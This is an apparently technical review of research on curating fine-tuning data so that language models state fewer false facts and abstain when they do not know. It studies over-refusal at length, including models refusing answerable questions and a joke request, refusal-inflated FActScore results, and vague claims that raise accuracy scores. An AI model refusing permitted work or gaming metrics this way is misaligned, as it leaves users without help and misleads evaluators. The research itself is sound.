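A model can be consistently and confidently wrong. If all ten samples give 1953 for the ferry service and the correct gold answer is 1951, the error shows up only when the samples are compared with the gold answer. NOVA would rank this example low, which keeps an unfamiliar fact out of the training data but also discards a correction to the model's mistake. If the gold answer contains the same mistake, the example gets the highest possible match score.

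CCP is only a rough guide to whether a model's claims are true. Wu and colleagues found that even at the threshold that best separated true from false claims in their models' answers, its balanced accuracy was only 57–66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, found that CCP was still the best overall of the methods they compared across 16 models and four languages. But its average precision was 69% even when they counted only the claims it ranked as most doubtful, stopping once it had caught a fifth of the errors. In one answer whose only error was a price, CCP also flagged several correct claims. These tests used models' own claims, so they don't directly measure whether a model can recall a claim in a gold answer. But similar false alarms there would lead UNITcut to delete facts that the model knows.

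Wording affects both methods. A weak base model may have learned a fact and still fail to state it in reply to a particular prompt. When Si and colleagues left out the solved examples that accompany each prompt, NOVA's biography score fell by 1.7 points with the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but by only 0.2 points with LLaMA-3-8B. CCP has a further weakness, because the model is given the earlier part of the gold answer when it scores each word. Once the answer has included the fact that Benedict is in Hubbard County, a later mention of the county is easy to predict, even if the model had never connected the two before.

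Ten samples are also too few to distinguish weak knowledge from none. A model that gives the right answer 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of missing it in all ten. NOVA's ranking favours facts that appear in every sample, but the experiments on short answers suggest also keeping facts the model recalls only sometimes. A curator could reserve part of the training set for examples with, say, three to seven matches out of ten.

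Long answers can also make a model seem not to know a subject it can describe well. Two long answers rarely entail each other, because each usually includes details that the other omits. In CCP, each extra content word can only raise a claim's uncertainty. If each content word scores 97%, a claim with two content words has an uncertainty of 6% and one with ten has 26%. By contrast, a model can confidently predict that a town "has a rich history" without knowing anything about it, so a curator who selects by confidence will tend to keep such vague phrases and cut the dates and names.

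## Should gold answers be replaced by answers the model can support?

UNITcut keeps a human-written answer and cuts the claims for which the model's uncertainty is high. A curator could instead have the base model write the whole answer, on the theory that a model mostly writes facts it learned in pretraining. But base models also produce made-up claims, which would then become training data. Three studies have compared human-written answers with answers that the model wrote or could at least recall, and their results differ on whether a model's own answers help.

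### More accurate answers, less accurate model

In a pilot for *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, a base model, write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and another ten with Wikipedia passages in its prompt. They fine-tuned the model on each set and tested it, without passages, on 183 other people. They also tried DPO with two kinds of preference pair. The table gives the share of supported facts, as measured by FActScore.

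| Model | Supported facts | Correct and wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 and 22.0 |
| Base model, with passages | 55.4% | 18.6 and 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 and 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 and 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate over less accurate, both from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 and 20.7 |
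| DPO, written with passages over written from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 and 34.9 |

The biographies written with passages were much more accurate, but training on them gave a less accurate model. The difference is about two points with SFT, which could be chance on 183 people, and 18 points with DPO. In the last row, every chosen biography drew on passages and every rejected one came from memory, so the model could learn to imitate any difference between them, such as the number of specific details. At test time it had no passages to take those details from, and it made about 11 more errors per biography than the model trained with SFT on the same kind of text.

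The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant. A model first classified each prompt by whether answering it required factual knowledge from Wikipedia. For the 1,013 prompts that did, the base model wrote ten answers each, using five similar prompts and their human answers as examples. The other 2,187 prompts, such as requests for stories, kept the human answer.

Compared with training on human answers throughout, this raised the share of supported facts in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. Wrong facts fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9, so the gain didn't come only from writing less. The share also rose from 38.6% to 41.4% on fact-seeking prompts from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, but didn't change on a third set of prompts. The base model, prompted with five example biographies and not fine-tuned,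 scored 53.1% on biographies, so using the model's own answers reduced the damage from fine-tuning but didn't eliminate it.

Lin and colleagues kept the human answers to non-factual prompts because using the model's own answers for every prompt gave worse results. On AlpacaEval, the model trained entirely on its own answers won 48.1% of comparisons against the model trained on human answers, while the model trained on the mixture won 51.2%.

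FLAME also has a preference stage. Ordinary DPO, with pairs chosen for helpfulness, made the standard model's biographies 22% longer and raised the number of wrong facts per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. FLAME adds pairs for fact-seeking prompts, in which a checker with access to Wikipedia picks the most and least accurate of four answers. The finished model gave 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong facts per biography, versus 24.6 and 35.0 for the standard model after DPO. It improved even though the checker's rankings of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with human rankings.

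### Wikipedia's text or the model's?

At the SFT stage, Lin and colleagues trained on the model's own answers without checking them. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) compared checked and unchecked text, using both gold and model-generated answers. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters that could already follow instructions, training them on biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. The gold text came from Wikipedia, and each model generated ten answers of its own per prompt.

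A program split each text into atomic claims and kept those that passed one of two filters. The document filter used MiniCheck to test each claim against the matching Wikipedia article. For the probe filter, the model read the claim, and a simple classifier called a probe used the model's internal representation of the last token to predict whether the claim was supported. Newman and colleagues had trained the probe on claims about other people or topics, labelled by MiniCheck. Another model then merged the surviving claims into a paragraph. If no claims survived, the training answer became an apology for not knowing.

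The probe rejected more claims than the document filter, so the training texts it produced would have been shorter. To prevent this, the researchers cut every version of a text to the number of claims in the version with the fewest. For Wikipedia's text without the probe, they assumed that every claim was true and kept the first ones up to that number. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B on biographies.

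| Training text | How claims were chosen | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | First few | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Mistral's own | At random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Mistral's own | Document | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Mistral's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

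Training on random claims from Mistral's own answers accounts for about half of the total improvement, from 29.6% to 53.4%. Those training texts were short and included apologies, and the model learned to write short biographies and to abstain. Comparisons between the fine-tuned models are more informative because those models write biographies of similar length and abstain at similar rates.

Here, random claims from Mistral's answers did no better than Wikipedia's text, so the model's own writing was the better training material only after filtering. Across the nine combinations of model and subject, random claims from a model's own answers beat Wikipedia's text in six. Adding the document filter improved the result in all nine, by 7 to 20 points.

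The probe did better still, by up to 8 points, even though it let more errors through. About 14% of the claims in its version of Mistral's biographies had no support in the Wikipedia article. Newman and colleagues suggest that claims the model believes are safer to train on than true claims that are unfamiliar to it. In biographies, the probe's advantage was smallest for the best-known people, as this explanation predicts.

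The probe also favoured vague claims. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted "Raumer published books", and only the document filter accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle. A model that learns to write vague sentences will seldom be wrong, yet each one still counts as a full claim in the table. Two annotators rated the detail in the probe-trained Mistral's biographies of 100 people, and only 37 biographies got the top mark from both. One that got the lowest mark read, in full, "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." The annotators didn't rate any other model's output, so it's unclear how much of the probe's advantage comes from vagueness.

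MiniCheck also filtered the documents' claims, labelled the probe's training data and scored the results. In a separate check, its labels matched human labels on 83% of biography claims, but any bias toward short, general claims would have affected all three steps.

On TriviaQA, where answers are only a few words long and leave less room for vagueness, the document filter did slightly better than the probe (72.9% against 71.0%), but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Training on the gold answers lowered Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%.

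### Evidence Rewrite

Becker and colleagues tested FLAME's SFT stage and UNITcut alongside two methods of their own, all with the same OpenAssistant prompts. Their first method, Evidence Rewrite, adds fact-checking to FLAME:

1. GPT-4o-mini judges whether a prompt needs factual knowledge. If it doesn't, the human answer stays.
2. The base model writes an answer, then a version twice as long with additional facts.
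3. GPT-4o-mini splits the longer version into claims and checks each against five passages from Wikipedia.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes a new answer from the supported claims alone. If too few are left, it writes a refusal, an abstention that says the model cannot answer.

The second step makes up for the claims lost in the third. Without the second step, the trained model's biographies of 500 people had fewer supported claims in total (2,453 instead of 3,663), and a smaller share of their claims was supported (37.8% instead of 42.3%). Longer training answers therefore don't necessarily make a model less accurate.

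### Recall Rewrite, worked on one claim

The second method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and removes whatever the base model can't recall. GPT-5-mini lists all the claims someone would have to know to write the answer, including unstated background. It writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5-mini then labels each of the ten answers as entailing the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

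Let e_j and d_j be the numbers of entailing and contradicting answers to question j. The claim counts as known if

|{j : e_j ≥ 1}| ≥ 2 and |{j : d_j ≥ 1}| ≤ 2.

At least two questions must get an entailing answer, and at most two may get a contradicting one. The minimum is two because a single question might give the answer away. Some contradictions are allowed because vague questions can have several right answers.

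One training prompt asks for the capital of Poland in 1640. The human answer includes the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, and all five questions about that claim ask for both the city and the year.

| Questions | First answer | Second answer | Entailing? | Contradicting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the five | Right | Right | Yes | No |
| The other three | Right | Wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin) | Yes | Yes |

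The order of the answers in the second row is arbitrary. All five questions count as entailing, so the claim easily passes the first condition. But three also count as contradicting, one more than allowed, so the rewriter deletes the claim. It does so even though nine of the ten answers gave the right year, the only new information in the claim, since another sentence had already named Warsaw as the capital. The nearly identical claim that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 passed with only four entailing answers because none contradicted it.

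The rule works better when a model consistently gives a different answer from the human one. In one example, the human answer gives dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewriter deleted the correct 85% figure and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

Overall, about 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. The average answer shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 of 3,467 answers became refusals. About a fifth of the deleted claims had no contradicting answers. They failed because too few answers stated the claim in full, sometimes since the question was too vague. Using GPT-5-mini cost about $44, or roughly $13,000 per million examples, not counting the cost of running the base model.

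### What the five training sets did

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on each version of the data. They tested the resulting models on biographies of 500 people and on WildHalu questions about 500 people, products, places and other things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. GPT-4o-mini judged the claims, and the figures exclude claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted.

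| Training data | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (standard SFT) | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNITcut | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
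| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME didn't improve accuracy here, although it did in the original study. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused to write half of the biographies and made about half as many supported claims as after standard SFT. UNITcut was the only method that made the biographies more accurate while losing almost no supported claims. Based on the shares in the table, UNITcut reduced unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 6,100, and Recall Rewrite reduced them to about 2,000.

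### How refusals raise the score

Becker and colleagues also report FActScore averaged over all 500 people, counting each refusal as 100% supported. A model that refused everything would therefore score 100%. The last column scores refusals as zero instead.

| Training data | FActScore, biographies | With refusals scored as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| FLAME | 33.4 | 32.2 |
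| UNITcut | 43.1 | 42.5 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 38.7 |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 26.0 |

Recall Rewrite drops from first place to last when refusals score zero. Zero is too harsh, since an honest refusal is better than an invented biography, but the size of the drop shows that the 42-point gain over standard SFT comes mainly from refusing more often. Becker and colleagues also attribute the score to a more cautious policy rather than better answers at equal coverage.

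The share of supported claims excludes refusals, but it still depends on which people the model refuses to write about. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people both models wrote about. For these people, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. This raises the share of true claims from about 48.5% to 56.3%. So only about 8 points of the 20-point gain in the larger table come from better biographies, and the rest come from skipping people the model knew little about.

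The Recall Rewrite model's refusals to describe people were mostly justified. For the people it refused to describe, only about 22% of the standard model's claims were true. For example, it refused when asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the standard model described as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. Its refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. Eight of the 55 were about subjects on which the standard model was mostly right, including the drug Lovenox, where all 21 of the standard model's claims were supported.

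The number of refusals in the training data also affects the results. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 refusals instead of 302, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's 45.1%. The model also made far fewer supported claims than UNITcut. A stricter recall rule raised its share to 49.8%. The evidence therefore favors UNITcut for curators who want informative answers, while Recall Rewrite suits applications where a false claim is much worse than a missing answer.

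Answer length can distort scores in a similar way. A model that states only the three best-known facts about each person will have a high share of supported claims. The original FActScore penalises answers with fewer than ten facts, but Lin and colleagues omitted the penalty because they measured helpfulness separately. They also report the numbers of correct and wrong facts, which shows when a model scores well by stating few facts.

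### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods in the main comparison differ in wording, length and refusals, as well as in how much the model must recall from memory. To isolate the effect of recall, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Among claims that required knowledge, one set kept only those known to the model, another kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and the third kept only unknown ones.

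| Known claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 78.7% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 79.0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is the best evidence that unknown claims in ordinary instruction data make a model less accurate. Raising the share of unknown claims from half to all made no further difference. An answer in which half the claims are unknown still requires the model to state several things it doesn't know, which may be enough to teach it to guess.

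All three training sets contained the same refusals, but only the model trained on known claims refused often. The other two sets also contained hundreds of answers that stated things the model couldn't recall, and these apparently offset the effect of the refusals. This fits the earlier finding that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

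Part of the gain in accuracy again comes from skipping difficult people. The training answers were also shorter in the third set, averaging 12.6 claims compared with 16.5 in the first, because unknown claims were scarcer. The shorter answers should, if anything, have helped the third set. The comparison covers one model and one data set.

### Refusing the wrong prompts

UnknownBench tests refusals directly by mixing answerable questions with unanswerable ones, which rest on false premises or mention invented things. The first two numbers in each row below are the shares of unanswerable questions the models refused. The last two are the shares of answerable questions they refused, calculated from the published precision and recall.

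| Type of question | Unanswerable, standard SFT | Unanswerable, Recall Rewrite | Answerable, standard SFT | Answerable, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| Nouns replaced with invented ones | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all three parts of the test. But it roughly doubled the rate of mistaken refusals, and in the last row it refused nearly half of the questions it should have answered. Overall accuracy fell by two points on the first part and rose by three or four on the second and third.

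Recall Rewrite had a similar side effect on the general benchmarks. It averaged 68.9 across coding, arithmetic, instruction following and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for standard SFT. Its instruction-following score fell from 57.5 to 54.3, entirely because it refused 30 of the 541 prompts. Many of the refused prompts needed little or no factual knowledge, such as a request for a joke about a man who works at the US tax office.

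Such refusals came from the training data. The rewriter had replaced the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" with a refusal. It also turned seven answers into refusals although the recall test had deleted nothing from them, and another 107 that had lost a quarter or less of the claims that required knowledge. Code appeared in 31% of the answers that became refusals, compared with 14% of the answers that survived. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when no claim has been deleted. A curator could also exempt creative prompts, as FLAME does.

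### Do later stages of training do the same job?

Developers rarely stop after SFT, so Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with the official 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models from each stage of post-training. The first three rows are official versions, and the last two are the OLMo 3 base model fine-tuned on OpenAssistant.

| Version of OLMo 3 | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
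|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 77.9% | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Official, after DPO | 76.6% | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Official, after program-checked rewards | 78.5% | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| Standard SFT on OpenAssistant | 77.9% | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| Recall Rewrite on OpenAssistant | 82.7% | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite did better than the full pipeline on WildHalu and worse on biographies. DPO raised the number of refused biographies from 9 to 200 but still increased the total number of supported claims, because the remaining biographies were much longer. A model can therefore refuse unfamiliar subjects without giving less correct information overall. The official versions had far more training data, and different data, so the effect of a stage can't be separated from the effect of its data in the table. Nobody has applied the later stages to a model trained with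 Recall Rewrite, so it's unknown whether the gains would combine.

### Why did FLAME help in one study and not in the other?

In the original study, replacing human answers with the model's own answers raised accuracy on biographies by almost five points. In the replication, it lowered accuracy by two points on biographies and by almost four on WildHalu. Both studies used OpenAssistant prompts and similar numbers of training steps, but they differed in many other ways.

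| | Lin and colleagues | Newman and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 70B, base | Three instruction-tuned models of about 7B | Qwen3 4B, base |
| Human-written text | OpenAssistant answers | Wikipedia articles | OpenAssistant answers |
| The model's own text | Ten answers per prompt, unfiltered | Ten per prompt, filtered or random | One per prompt, unfiltered for FLAME |
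| Training and test tasks | Different | The same | Different |
| Judge | A Llama model with Wikipedia passages | MiniCheck with one article | GPT-4o-mini, unresolved claims left out |

Filtering accounts for much of the difference between Newman's results and the failed replication. Checking the model's own answers helped in all nine of Newman's combinations. It also helped in Becker and colleagues' work, where Evidence Rewrite beat FLAME by about four points on biographies even without the longer drafts. But filtering can't explain why FLAME originally worked, because Lin and colleagues didn't filter their SFT data.

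The starting model's size may matter. A 70-billion-parameter model probably fabricates less than a 4-billion-parameter one, so its unfiltered answers would contain fewer errors to learn. But accuracy can't be the only factor, because training Mistral on random claims from its own plot summaries worked much better than training it on Wikipedia's, even though only 13.6% of its claims about plots had support before fine-tuning.

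The number of answers per prompt is another candidate. If a model trains on fresh samples from its own distribution, the expected change to its weights is zero, because

Σ_y P_θ(y | x) ∇_θ log P_θ(y | x) = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt x. Ten varied answers come closer to this ideal than one answer seen five times, as in the replication, which pushes the model towards whatever that answer happened to claim. Becker and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher, which would strengthen the push. The argument is only approximate, since both groups sampled with worked examples in the prompt that were absent during training, and no study has tested it.

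Different judges could change the size of an effect but are less likely to reverse it, because each study used the same judge for both models. The human answers are nearly the same in both studies, but they may contain more claims unknown to one base model than to another. More of those claims were presumably unknown to the 4-billion-parameter model in the replication, which should have favoured FLAME, so the failure is still unexplained. To settle the matter, someone could train a small and a large model from one family in separate runs on human answers, on one of the model's own answers per prompt, and on ten of its own answers per prompt, with and without a filter. Comparing the numbers of true and false claims only on subjects that every model answered would prevent refusals from determining the result.

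## What should the training answer say when the information is missing?

An answer can be missing from the source, from the model's memory or from both. The passage about the invented Skerra lighthouse, used earlier, gives the tower's height and the year its last keeper left. If a prompt asks who designed the lighthouse, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the base model may or may not have learned that it was Thomas Orr. Before writing the gold answer, a curator needs to know whether the source contains the information and whether the base model has learned it.

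| Prompt | The base model can recall Orr | The base model can't recall Orr |
|---|---|---|
| A passage that names him | "Thomas Orr designed it." | "Thomas Orr designed it." |
| A passage that doesn't | "The passage doesn't name the designer." An assistant that may use its memory can add "From general knowledge, it was Thomas Orr." | "The passage doesn't name the designer, and I don't know who it was." |
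| No passage | "Thomas Orr designed it." | "I don't know who designed it." |

An annotator can check the answer "The passage doesn't name the designer" by reading the passage, and it is true whichever model is trained on it. Whether "I don't know" is true depends on the model. If a curator writes "I don't know" wherever a passage lacks the answer, a model that remembers the designer's name will learn to withhold facts it can recall. The data therefore needs two labels, one for whether the source contains the answer and one for whether the model can recall it.

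The question can also be incomplete, as when someone asks how tall "the lighthouse" is without saying which. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that in 471 attempts to answer such questions, models stated an assumption or noted the missing context only 27 times. In the training answer, the model should ask which lighthouse the user means. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to follow each refusal with a clarification.

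### Missing or nonexistent?

Abstentions can make false claims, depending on how they are worded. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about the video game Minecraft, using a search collection that ended in March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concern content documented only after that date. One is about how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

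Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognised item and so would provide 0 points, but the correct answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's reply a premise denial and don't count it as an abstention, since a collection that doesn't mention an item can't show that the item doesn't exist.

Without retrieval, letting models reason before answering significantly lowered the rate of correct abstentions in 8 of 13 models. In most of the lost abstentions, the model denied the question's premise instead. The findings about reasoning changed under a looser rule that counted denials as abstentions. A curator who uses a similarly loose judge to select abstentions would therefore put false denials into the training data.

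### Finding passages that lack the answer

The easiest way to make an unanswerable example is to take an ordinary question and supply passages that don't answer it. If the passages are chosen at random, a model can learn to abstain only when they are off topic. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead searched for irrelevant passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning.

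*DeclineCraft* is a test set, but a curator could build training data with the same procedure:

1. A model writes a short scenario based on passages from the older version of the Minecraft wiki.
2. A program looks for related passages among pages created later.
3. The model lists facts that appear in a later passage but not in the three most similar older ones, then writes a question about one of them.
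4. A second model checks that the older passages neither state nor imply the fact and don't answer the question.

For 71% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages behind the scenario, which was related to the question but didn't contain the missing fact. The answerable questions came from the same pipeline, and the researchers chose the question-writing model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording. This matters even more in training, where a model could learn to abstain whenever a question is phrased in a certain way.

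### R-Tuning

To label what the model doesn't know, a curator has to test it. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-Tuning*, an early method that later work often uses for comparison. The base model answers every training question once. Questions where its answer matches the gold answer go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.

Suppose the model names the wrong designer for the Skerra lighthouse. In the main version of R-Tuning, the training text keeps the gold answer, "Thomas Orr", adds a fixed question asking whether the answer is accurate, and ends with "I am unsure". Examples in the certain set end with "I am sure". A variant replaces the gold answer with an expression of uncertainty.

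The main version still trains the model to produce the name it couldn't recall. The replacement variant avoids this, much like the "I don't know" labels that prevented the late decline in accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

A single test answer is also a noisy measure of what a model knows. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, which would put the question in the certain set. Zhang and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers to each question and marking the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This method needs no gold answers, but it marks half the data as uncertain no matter how much the model knows.

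R-Tuning models refused 87–99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, such as ones with false premises or invented concepts, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1–35%. But the sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Keeping the answer and adding a note

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among ten good ones, and withholding the whole answer would lose the good ones too. UNITref, the companion to UNITcut, keeps the whole gold answer. Wu and colleagues score its claims as they do for UNITcut, then append a "reflection" section that lists the uncertain ones.

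Suppose the gold answer gives the Skerra lighthouse's height, its designer (Thomas Orr) and the year its last keeper left, and only the claim about Orr is above the uncertainty threshold. The training answer is the unchanged gold answer, followed by a note that the model is not sure Orr designed the lighthouse. If no claim is above the threshold, the note expresses confidence in the whole answer. If more than ten claims are above it, the note says that the model is unconfident about most of the information.

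The models learned to write these notes, but the notes barely distinguished true claims from false ones. Their balanced accuracy was 50.5–55.4%, where chance is 50%. Even at 55.4%, a false claim was only about 11 percentage points more likely than a true one to appear in the note. The notes were better at predicting the uncertainty score (57–72%), so the score itself causes much of the problem.

Apart from the notes, UNITref's answers were about as accurate as those from ordinary SFT and lacked UNITcut's gain, as expected, since UNITref trains on the same unfamiliar claims as ordinary SFT. A reader who trusted the notes would check some true claims and leave many false ones unchecked.

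### How much abstention data does it take?

A small share of the data can be enough to change how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed 2.5% of the SFT examples for each of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They chose the examples with influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example slightly more weight would affect a chosen behaviour. If f measures how probable the model makes a set of abstentions, the influence of example z is

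I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where L is the training loss on z and H describes the curvature of the total loss. A positive score predicts that extra weight on z would make abstention more likely.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with abstentions consistently made the models abstain on a larger share of unanswerable questions, and the effect was larger than when the replaced answers came from random examples. This suggests that rewriting the answers in a few well-chosen examples is more effective than deleting or reweighting those examples.

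The replacement answers were abstentions worded in different ways, so that the models wouldn't depend on one phrase. Luo and colleagues report that the changes were mostly in relevant behaviour. But their main measure is recall, which doesn't measure whether a model also refuses questions it should answer.

### What Google discloses about Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that adding data that encourages hedging, refusals and attribution to the context improved the model's factuality scores without lowering its other scores.

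That account is a single sentence in the section on data filtering. It omits examples of the data, how much there was, and which factuality metrics improved. It also treats the three kinds of data as one, although attribution teaches a model to show where a claim came from, while hedging and refusal teach it to express doubt. It's unclear whether the "other metrics" included refusals of answerable questions. The statement is good evidence that Google found the data worth including, but it's too vague for another developer to copy the method.

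Hedging is probably the hardest of the three to teach well. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so the hedges were somewhat informative. But three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Training a model to hedge more often would help only if it added hedges mainly to wrong answers.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

Even good abstention data may have little effect if later training or evaluation penalises abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models continue to guess because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper score answers this way, and the tenth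 gives partial credit for abstaining.

They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with t stated in the prompt. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but by its own formula that penalty corresponds to t = 2/3.)

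Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of getting each of the others right. Under ordinary scoring, it averages 70 points if it guesses on the others and gets 60 if it abstains. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing lowers its average to −20, while abstaining still earns 60.

The same arithmetic can guide labelling. If a model answers a question correctly in seven samples out of ten, the training label should be the correct answer when the prompt sets t at 0.5 and an abstention when it sets t at 0.9. A data set that always uses the same label has a built-in threshold, even if the curator didn't choose it deliberately.

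The calculation shows which strategy earns the most points, but not that benchmark scores caused any particular model to guess. Models can also learn to guess from SFT, which involves no scoring, if the gold answers contain facts they don't know. The experiments by Kang and colleagues support the argument more directly, since their model learned to guess or abstain according to the rewards for each, but those were training rewards rather than benchmark scores.

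The rule also assumes that a model can estimate p. If its estimates are as poor as UNITref's notes suggest, a penalty will suppress right answers along with wrong ones. Many answers are also only partly right, but the paper's framework counts a biography with one false date as an error, the same as one that is entirely invented. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but consider them better than giving no credit for abstention.

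### Refusing questions the model could answer

The main drawback of abstention data is over-refusal. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which relabelling wrongly answered questions with "I don't know" cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%. The model had stopped answering many questions it could have answered correctly.

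They blame part of this on similar questions with opposite labels. If a model can name the designer of one lighthouse but not another, it may represent the two questions almost identically, yet the gold answer is a name for one and "I don't know" for the other. Their method, CRaFT, samples ten answers to each question and measures how similar they are as well as how many are right. It keeps the gold answers to questions that the model answers correctly and consistently, relabels those with wrong and varied answers as "I don't know", and drops many of the cases in between. But it also tends to drop questions that the model consistently gets wrong, and these confident errors are the ones a curator would most want to correct.

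Teaching a model to abstain is harder when it also receives passages. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese questions, with and without search results. They trained one model using R-Tuning without passages, where the training answer to unknown questions was "I don't know". They trained a second with irrelevant passages, where the training answer was the gold answer if the model knew it and a refusal otherwise. A third, "mixed" model also saw examples that combined relevant and irrelevant passages, always with the gold answer.

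In the table, precision is the share of refusals that were justified because the model didn't know the answer. Recall is the number of justified refusals divided by the total number of justified refusals and wrong answers, a definition inferred from the published figures. Over-refusal is the share of questions whose answers the model knew but refused to give.

| Passages in the test prompt | Training | Precision | Recall | Over-refusal |
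|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No extra training | 100% | 4.4% | 0% |
| None | R-Tuning | 71.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| None | Irrelevant passages | 80.6% | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| Ten irrelevant | No extra training | 50.5% | 25.7% | 35.5% |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 52.1% | 65.1% | 67.8% |
| Ten irrelevant | Irrelevant passages | 67.7% | 54.1% | 27.0% |
| Ten irrelevant | Mixed | 83.3% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

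R-Tuning caused moderate over-refusal without passages, but when the search results were useless, it made the model refuse two-thirds of the questions it knew the answers to. Training with irrelevant passages worked better in that setting. But when one of the ten passages contained the answer, the model trained this way refused 23% of questions and handled 78.7% correctly, compared with 86.3% for the model without extra training. The mixed model almost never refused. None of these data sets taught the model both to abstain reliably when the passages were useless and to answer reliably when they were useful.

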